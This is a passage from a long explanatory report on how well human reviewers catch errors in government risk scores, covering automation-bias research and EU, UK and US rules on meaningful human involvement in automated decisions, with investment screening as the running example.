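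The Home Office's worry about gaming is more persuasive for investors than for migrants, because investors can arrange their ownership around a known cut-off, while migrants can do little about most of what is in a government file. CFIUS therefore has a better reason than a visa office to hide the details of a score, but hiding them will make outsiders slower to find its mistakes. The public learned about the visa grades and IPIC because charities sued or spent a year demanding documents, and CFIUS files are harder to obtain.

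CFIUS may also have the problem that border staff had with Helios. Some of its information on unfiled deals comes from commercial databases that it does not control. If a database wrongly lists a pension fund as owned by a foreign state, an analyst who spots the error can drop the case. But the fund's next purchase will produce the same flag for a different analyst unless the vendor corrects the entry or CFIUS keeps its own list of corrections.

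## Do human reviewers catch a score's mistakes?

An analyst can drop a wrongly flagged pension fund only after noticing that the database entry is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people notice such errors in many studies, with conflicting results. Most of these studies involved judgments about criminal defendants, job applicants or pictures rather than investment deals.

Reviewers can trust a score too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to act on a wrong score, or to overlook a problem because no flag appeared. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject a correct score and rely on their own worse judgement. Counting how often reviewers follow scores doesn't reveal either failure, because following a score is sensible when it is correct.

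Much of this research predates 2025. The older experiments are still relevant to checklists and statistical scores, which have changed little, but they are a poor guide to how reviewers perform when they use current language models.

### Reviewers with no information of their own

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people in the United States through an online job marketplace. Each read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would miss a court date or be arrested again. Some participants also saw a statistical model's estimate. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what each had done after release.

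Each estimate's score was 1 minus the square of its error. Someone who put a defendant's risk at 30% scored 1 − 0.3², or 0.91, if the defendant stayed out of trouble, and 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, if not.

| Green and Chen's pretrial experiment | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Harmless defendants rated high-risk, with a 50% cut-off | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

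Seeing the score made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying it. Of the participants who saw it, 64.1% did worse than the score on their 25 cases and 23.7% did better, some of them presumably by luck. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy had no detectable relationship to its actual accuracy on their cases.

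The score was mediocre, with an AUC of 0.67, similar to that of the tools American courts use. But the participants had little to improve it with. The profiles contained the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so anyone who departed from the score was usually reinterpreting the same evidence. The participants were also lay people, and half finished the task in 12 minutes or less.

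The experiment's conditions are much closer to those of an analyst who goes through a list of unfiled deals and sees only a score and the database fields that produced it than to those of a CFIUS reviewer with a full file and several weeks. Such an analyst may well do no better than the score, and the experiment suggests that the analyst's confidence would not indicate accuracy.

Scores can also affect how people weigh risk against other things. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 lay participants make simulated government decisions. In the pretrial setting, those who saw a score became more sensitive to increases in risk when choosing whom to detain, which widened the gap in detention between black and white defendants. Someone can therefore estimate a danger more accurately and still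 make a worse decision if the decision also depends on something the score doesn't measure, such as a defendant's liberty. For the same reason, an investment reviewer who sees a number for the threat, but none for how well a mitigation agreement would contain it, might lean towards refusal.

### Who is better at the task

Real judges have more information than Green and Chen's participants did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received risk scores for randomly selected arrested people and decided the other cases without scores. The tool rates the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, adds a yes-or-no warning about violent crime, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature.

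*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the same experiment to test whether the tool improved the judge's decisions, and finds no improvement in accuracy. It also finds that the tool alone would generally have done worse than the judge did with or without its help, the reverse of Green and Chen's result. The evidence comes from only one judge, and the researchers had to estimate how the tool would have performed alone because it never decided any cases by itself. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that software always outperforms a person with a real file and real experience.

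*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) suggests why the two studies came out differently. It combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that unrelated tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

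That average combines two opposite results. When the people were better than the software, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the software was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Both results appeared in one of the original experiments, which used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73% of the time, the people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the software was again right 73% of the time, but the people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both the online participants and the judge.

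If this is right, reviewers help least where agencies most want to use a score, because agencies mainly buy software for tasks it does better than their staff. Agencies can avoid this by giving the reviewer a different task from the software's. For example, software could trace a fund's owners while the reviewer judges what the ownership means. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Their results were encouraging, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

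Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people or AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Dividing up the work was again associated with better results, though the researchers caution that the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

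The update excludes rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so it applies to reviewers who work with a language model and provides no new evidence on cargo-style scores. Because it includes only published, peer-reviewed experiments, most of its models are older than the ones a reviewer would use today. Better models would probably improve the software's performance more than the person's, which could increase the loss from adding a person.

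These findings don't mean that an agency should let the better performer, human or score, decide alone. The researchers could identify the better performer because they knew the right answers, which an investment agency rarely does. Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. A reviewer who makes fifty easy decisions slightly worse but stops one disastrous purchase will have a poor average, yet may be well worth employing.

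### Hotline staff who distrusted the right scores

Many governments have made a human reviewer their main safeguard against an algorithm's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that call for such review. The policies depend on people being able to catch the errors, but rarely cite evidence that they can, and Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot do so reliably. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a reviewer's presence makes a bad tool seem safe enough to adopt and lets the agency blame a junior employee when it fails. Green therefore wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

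Some of those 41 documents concern a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The best evidence on the other side also comes from there. Since August 2016 the county has used software to score calls to its child-welfare hotline from 1 to 20. Staff listen to the caller and decide whether to investigate. If the software predicts a high enough risk that a child will end up in foster care or another placement, it labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

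The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong data into some scores. Among other problems, the live system sometimes recorded a zero where a family had a history with public services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with staff decisions up to the end of 2017. An experimenter could hardly have introduced such errors deliberately, since that would have meant giving staff false information about children in danger.

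Staff investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label and 57% of those given that label by mistake, a fairly small difference. They were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited the families agreed with them, opening a case for more than half of the underestimated families and 15% of the others in that range.

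The results don't show that staff could catch every kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if the model would have given a different one with the correct data, so they didn't test whether staff notice when the model misjudges a family on good data. The errors they studied were also unusually easy to catch, because staff could open the original records and see the history that the software had missed. The equivalent in investment review is a database that misses an owner who appears in the company's own filing.

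De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the records was a major reason for the good result. They also point out that these staff had learned to read a file before the tool arrived. People who start the job with a score on the screen might never learn to read a file without one. A government that introduced scores into investment review might therefore get its best human oversight in the first few years and slowly lose it as experienced staff left.

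A summary written by a language model could weaken this safeguard. The Allegheny tool displayed a number without an explanation, so staff who wanted to know why a family scored 17 had to open the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the tool had listed its inputs, staff might have spotted the fault sooner, or might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records. A fluent two-page summary of an investment file gives a reviewer even less reason to open the file. The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 pooled analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when it included explanations. Neither result shows whether explanations help people notice missing information.

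### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also be sceptical of some people's scores and not others'. When people follow advice more readily because it matches a stereotype, researchers call it selective adherence. It is harder to detect than automation bias because a reviewer who does it still overrides the software fairly often and can seem independent.

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer to algorithms and whether they follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the first two, members of the public received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in that sense. But in the second experiment, people were more willing to accept a prediction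 of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. This is encouraging for government screening, but the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination than usual.

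Online participants in Green and Chen's first experiment showed something similar to selective adherence. When the score was higher than unaided participants would have guessed, people moved 68% of the way towards it for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the score was lower, race made almost no difference. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of cases with black defendants and 22% of those with white defendants. This second gap seems to have come mostly from facts that differed between the groups, such as earlier convictions. The score already took convictions into account, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

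An investment reviewer could easily count a buyer's nationality twice. If a score includes points for Chinese ownership, a reviewer who sees a high score and a Chinese buyer may treat them as two separate reasons for concern. Reviewers can avoid this mistake only if they know what went into the score.

Professional experience doesn't necessarily protect against a biased tool. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in 2025 in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Even with the fair system, their own biases affected the outcome.

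These professionals may have had little chance of noticing the discrimination, because a recommendation to prefer one qualified applicant over another can look reasonable on its own. The discrimination appears only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations. Individual reviewers, however conscientious, are badly placed to do this, so the job belongs to the people who govern the system.

### Cadets, aircraft and a little knowledge

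In the experiments closest to national security work, people identified military aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden plane belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

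People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer after seeing an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with modest knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, arguing that a little learning makes people think they understand AI before they know its limits.

The pattern doesn't show that experts made fewer mistakes. The experiment's main measure was whether people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right. People who switch less often avoid some bad advice but miss some good advice. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and an agency would soon stop using a tool that inaccurate.

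*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is a follow-up that separates right advice from wrong. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer about half as often as the survey group, in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

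One possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising planes. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who can't identify the plane have little reason to reject anyone's advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so something else about the cadets probably matters too. Kahn and colleagues suggest it is the cadets' military training, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

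They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. They say they looked at trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the 1,592 trials they count for the public roughly match the total number of easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. The count therefore seems to include many trials in which the person's first answer was correct and the advice agreed with it, so the person had no reason to change it.

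Older research suggests that experts can be too dismissive of algorithmic advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in several experiments that lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. People who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Those professionals worked in American national security, so the finding is relevant to investment review. An experienced analyst who has seen many poor flags may have good reason to distrust the next one, or may distrust it only out of habit.

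### Feedback, time and the price of disagreeing

Experts can correct such habits only if they find out when they were wrong. Some studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. The hotline staff got some feedback on their decisions because an investigator visited the family. A CFIUS analyst who judges buyers' intentions rarely gets such feedback, and after twenty years without it can become very confident but no more accurate.

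Accurate software can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier studies, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, since checking a tool that is nearly always right seems like a waste of time. It also means that reviewers will be least attentive to the most reliable tools and will miss their rare mistakes. Agencies that improve a tool should not assume that their reviewers will remain as careful as before.

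Studies described by De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that people tend to rely more on software when they are short of time or the task is complicated, and less when they have to answer to others for their decisions. Both findings are relevant to a committee that is trying to speed up its reviews and rarely has to explain them in public.

The effect of making disagreement harder is less clear. The British immigration tool requires officials to write an explanation only when they reject a recommendation, which seems likely to deter them from doing so. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a mandatory label, and they still did so in a third of cases. The requirement may still have had some effect. Before the tool existed, staff investigated 58% of the calls that would have earned the label if the software had scored them correctly, and afterwards they investigated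 71%. The county's data can't show whether the rise was due to the information in the score, the trouble of asking a supervisor, or both.

The consequences of an error also affect which mistakes people accept. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of judges in Maryland, where clerical errors had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient, at least for violent offences. Investment reviewers might instead be more willing to accept scores that are too harsh, because an official who wrongly clears a dangerous buyer could be called before Congress, while one who wrongly delays a harmless buyer will mostly face complaints from its lawyers.

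### When there is almost nothing to find

Even a skilled and unhurried reviewer may miss threats because they are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like bags in an airport X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but people who rarely find anything give up sooner and more readily conclude that nothing is there. Newly trained airport screeners showed the same tendency in later work.

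Reading a file is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a picture, so these percentages don't apply directly to investment review. But the tendency could well carry over. An analyst who has cleared sixty flagged deals in a row will probably expect to clear the next one too.

Flagging should help with this, because it makes real threats less rare among the cases reviewers see. In the earlier invented example, it raised the share of dangerous deals from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 12. Suppose the reviewers missed 16% of the dangerous deals, as Wolfe's volunteers did at a similar frequency. They would catch 7 or 8 of the 9 that the software had flagged, so the system would stop 7 or 8 of the original 10.

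Reviewing flagged deals can therefore only reduce the number of dangerous ones that the system stops. It is still worth doing, because otherwise the government would have to treat 100 harmless buyers as threats. Human review can protect the public from dangerous deals that the score missed only if somebody also checks the deals without a flag, though officials often describe the reviewer as an additional protection. In the example, one dangerous deal remains among 4,891. Targets this rare are about the hardest for people to find, so a reviewer who skims all the deals will probably miss it. Checking a small sample carefully is unlikely to find that deal either, but over several years it could reveal what kinds of deal the score misses.

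### What an override rate can show

An agency that wants to prove that its reviewers think for themselves usually reports how often they override the software. This figure is easy to collect, but it doesn't show which reviewers are good. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and three reviewers each review all 1,000.

| Invented example: 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong | Careful reviewer | Haphazard reviewer | Reviewer who accepts everything |
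|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 18 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 2 | 19 or 20 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 4 | about 39 | 20 |

The careful reviewer and the haphazard reviewer both override 2% of the software's recommendations, but the careful one removes most of its mistakes while the haphazard one nearly doubles them. A reviewer who never looks at a file leaves fewer mistakes than the haphazard one. If the software improved until only one recommendation in 1,000 was wrong, a perfect reviewer would override only that one, and would be almost impossible to tell apart from someone who accepts everything.

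High override rates are no easier to interpret. According to Green and Chen, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk tool in 2011. The tool recommended release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. Judges must have departed from the recommendation for more than half of all defendants, but the figures don't show whether they were protecting the public or jailing people for no good reason. It is also unclear whether staff at the European passenger units are right to discard about four flags in five.

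An override rate becomes informative when an agency can calculate it separately for right and wrong recommendations. The careful reviewer in the example overrides 90% of the wrong ones and 0.2% of the right ones, while the haphazard reviewer overrides about 2% of each. The Allegheny study is valuable because the fault in the county's system made this comparison possible. If the researchers had known only that staff rejected 34% of mandatory labels, they could not have told whether that was good. A change in the overall rate can also be a useful warning. If the rate suddenly halves after a new deadline or a staff cut, someone should find out why, though the software may simply have improved.

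Investment agencies could classify recommendations about checkable facts, such as who owns a fund, as right or wrong. For judgements about a buyer's intentions, they would mostly have to compare one reviewer with another. If two people read the same file separately and disagree, that at least shows the case was hard. If they agree, they may both be right, or they may both have been influenced by a score they saw before reading.

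## What does the law require the human to do?

In European law, how often reviewers follow a score can help settle whether a person made the decision, though it is poor evidence of the reviewers' skill. The main rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that this is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

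There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards, but the legislature has some freedom to choose them.

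### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee complete the final step. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency it concerned. The agency calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the result to banks. When an applicant who had been refused a loan asked how the score worked, the agency replied that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

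The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It mattered that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters. The court also worried about a gap in protection, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that knew how the score worked would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank would be unable to give one.

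The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells risk scores to a government. If officials refused nearly every applicant with a red grade, the vendor's grade might legally count as the decision. This would be hard to argue about the European passenger units, which discard about four in five flags.

The test has the same weakness as an override rate, since officials who rightly follow a very accurate score will appear to be approving it automatically. But the court set no percentage, and a judge could also ask what reviewers do with each file. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when the same agency calculates the score and makes the decision, because that agency is already accountable for both.

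### What makes a review meaningful

Under guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in 2018, token human involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not mention time, so a reviewer with full authority but only two minutes per file might technically satisfy them, although people tend to rely on software more when they are short of time.

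Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was produced by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement qualify. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026.

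Failing the British test has milder consequences than failing the European one. Article 22 starts from a ban on fully automated decisions, while the Act generally permits them unless they use especially sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. For ordinary data, British law therefore mostly guarantees human involvement after the decision, on request.

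The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, is more specific about the reviewer's purpose. From July 10, 2027, banks and other regulated firms may use automated processes to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, but only with "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where the decision concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

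This rule also covers decisions in the customer's favour. A bank needs human intervention to relax its checks on a customer as well as to tighten them. Most of the other rules protect only the person who suffers an adverse decision, and nobody has a right to demand that an official review a dangerous stranger's approval. However, the regulation does not list closing an alert about an existing customer's payment as a decision that needs a human.

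### Explaining what the software actually did

To contest a score, a person first has to know how it was produced. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, but an Austrian court found clear signs that this information did not match the profile behind the refusal.

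The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency could not satisfy that right by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

That kind of explanation helps an honest applicant, but it would also tell a dishonest investor how to restructure around a cut-off. The credit agency raised a milder version of this problem when it claimed its method was a trade secret. The court required the agency to give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that national law cannot, as a general rule, exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

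A language model can write a fluent explanation of its recommendation on request, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that recommendation. The words "actually applied" suggest that a merely plausible explanation would not be enough.

The ruling concerns decisions under Article 22, so an individual may lose this particular right to an explanation if the agency shows that a person made a meaningful decision. If an official reads the file but relies heavily on a score, the applicant could learn less about the score than after a fully automated refusal.

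The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm briefing from summer 2026, reports that the amendments were still under negotiation. The existing text of Article 22 therefore still applied at that point.

### Air passengers and self-learning systems

The scheme for screening air passengers is legal only if it includes a human check. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the 2016 law already required staff to review every match individually by non-automated means. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the scheme. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the law but limited the powers under it to what is strictly necessary.

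The court accepted that the software produced a "fairly substantial number" of false positives. According to an analysis on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023), the court held that the system's suitability essentially depends on whether the human verification works properly. Governments must therefore give reviewers clear and precise rules, keep records so that the reviewing units can monitor themselves, and ensure that units in different countries review matches uniformly.

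These requirements go further than Article 22. The judgment also requires common criteria so that reviewers treat similar passengers alike, whereas a reviewer with complete freedom might satisfy a test of authority alone. But the court relied on the human check without evidence of its accuracy.

The court also banned self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review", as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The paper adds that the court was also concerned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match, which would deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

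How much this forbids is debatable, according to Verfassungsblog. A model that changes its own criteria without review is clearly forbidden. A model that engineers train, test and then freeze might be lawful on that ground, but it could still be too opaque for anyone to explain a match. Current language models have the same problem, because nobody can fully trace how they produce an answer, even though their weights stay fixed while officials use them.

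The judgment binds passenger units, not investment authorities. The court's concern about remedies could matter more widely, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies as well as people the right to go to court.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed list of what an overseer should be able to do, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers of a "high-risk" system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or override that output in any situation, and stop the system safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

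Article 14 also requires that the system reach its users in a form that enables them "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which it calls automation bias. A short training course could meet this modest requirement without improving anyone's judgement, since people with a little knowledge of AI were more easily swayed by its advice in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised the bias, and that tests for compliance will be complex.

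One provision does specify how the review must work. When software uses remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance by their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover ordinary risk scores. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

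The list of high-risk uses includes migration and borders. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples of software that scores a traveller to help guards decide on further checks, flags named people who apply for travel permits, or ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying. The British visa tool would probably have counted as high-risk if it had been an AI system in the EU.

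Those last conditions matter because the Act applies only to AI. The Commission does not count an engine that applies fixed rules as AI, so a hand-written checklist like the American cargo rules could fall outside the Act even if it sorted people. But if AI produces risk indicators for groups and a rule engine applies them to named travellers, the Commission counts the combination as one high-risk system. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, whether or not it uses AI.

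Whether software is high-risk also depends on what the developer says its output describes. Software that flags a traveller because their car took unusually long between two points is high-risk, but software that uses the same data to send the car for a technical inspection is not, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. The Commission also exempts neutral summaries of asylum interviews as preparatory work, if they do not assess credibility or suggest an outcome. However, the British pilot produced some incomplete summaries, which could mislead an official even if they contained no opinion.

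None of the duties in Article 14 applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July and moved the date for these uses to December 2, 2027. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. High-risk systems already in use before the new date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

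The EU's large border databases have even longer to comply. Slides from eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs them, give a deadline of December 31, 2030 for AI components that enter service before August 2, 2027. According to some reports, the European travel permit system is expected to start in the spring of 2027. If it does, any AI in it could run for more than three years before the Act's requirements apply.

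The July amendments also weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, and the European Parliament and Council state that this does not require any individual to have a specific level of knowledge. The two institutions wanted to spare smaller companies a burden, which is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot, but the change also applies to an agency that screens people for security risks.

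Another amendment lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This may help the people who govern a score find discrimination that individual reviewers miss, but the amendment does not require anyone to look for it.

### Why investment screening mostly falls outside

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include foreign investment. The list covers eight areas, such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe it as exhaustive, and the Commission can extend it only through a formal legal procedure. The draft was open for comment until June 23, 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), so details may change, but the list itself is in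 the Act.

Under the draft guidelines, human involvement has "no effect" on whether a use is high-risk, because classification depends on the system's purpose. An agency cannot take a traveller score out of the high-risk category by having an officer approve each result. By the same logic, an investment score would not become high-risk just because nobody reviewed it.

The Act's categories also tend to concern people rather than companies. For example, the European Commission says that software that assesses a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet is not high-risk. The draft says this holds even when a lender assesses the owner who backs a company loan, since the company is the main beneficiary. An investment authority would often be in a similar position, because it examines an owner to decide about a company's purchase.

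Data protection law makes the same distinction. The GDPR protects the personal data of human beings, so a company has no right under Article 22 to have a person review its score. The owner's nationality, career and travel are personal data, but the company's turnover and product list are not.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private firm uses them (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this conflicts with a 2020 judgment in which the CJEU limited the national security exemption to purely governmental activity. On that view, EU data protection law still applies if the state relies on personal data that private companies collected, so a ministry that bought its ownership data from a commercial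 database might have to comply with the GDPR.

The word "exclusively" could also cause trouble for governments. EU investment law covers threats to "security or public order", which is broader than national security. According to the Verfassungsblog analysis, the court reserves national security for serious threats that are present or foreseeable, and treats more general and permanent dangers as public security. A tool that screens hundreds of ordinary purchases would be hard to place wholly in either category. A ministry could fail to show that its tool serves only national security and still have no obligations under Article 14, because investment screening is not a high-risk use.

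In investment cases, the strongest requirement for a human comes from investment law. A British minister who makes a final order against a deal must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. An American president can block a purchase only after finding credible evidence of a threat. Software cannot hold these beliefs for them. But these requirements apply at the end of the process, and neither law specifies who must look at a deal before an agency decides not to pursue it.

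### The American memorandum

The main American rules are instructions to agencies. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for important decisions. A use can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision, so agencies can no longer exempt a tool just because a human reviews its output.

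Agencies have had to meet the memorandum's minimum practices since April 2026. For high-impact uses, they must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

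Unlike the GDPR, the memorandum covers some effects on an "entity" as well as on an individual. Its definition also includes effects on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. A score that led CFIUS to oppose a company's purchase could plausibly qualify. However, a memorandum of this kind directs agencies and generally gives an investor no rights to enforce in court.

The memorandum also does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems partly by their function, such as intelligence work, and partly by whether the agency protects them at all times under procedures for classified information. A CFIUS tool on a classified network would therefore probably be exempt. A Treasury tool that sorted news stories and commercial deal data on an ordinary network might not be, even if it did much the same job. If officials moved that tool to the classified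 network so that it could also read intelligence reports, the memorandum would probably stop applying to it just as its output became more influential.

### One owner, several scores

Suppose an engineer from Singapore owns 70% of a company that wants to buy a German maker of drone sensors. A screening authority's software gives the company and the engineer high risk scores, partly because the engineer once worked at a foreign state laboratory. The table shows how the rules apply to each of them. In the British and American rows, the sensor maker is in Britain or the United States instead of Germany.

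| Rule | Status in December 2026 | The engineer | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Perhaps, if software alone decided | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2, 2027 | Not for investment screening | No |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | From July 10, 2027 | Yes, as a bank's customer | Probably, as a bank's customer |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force | Perhaps, if no human was meaningfully involved | No |
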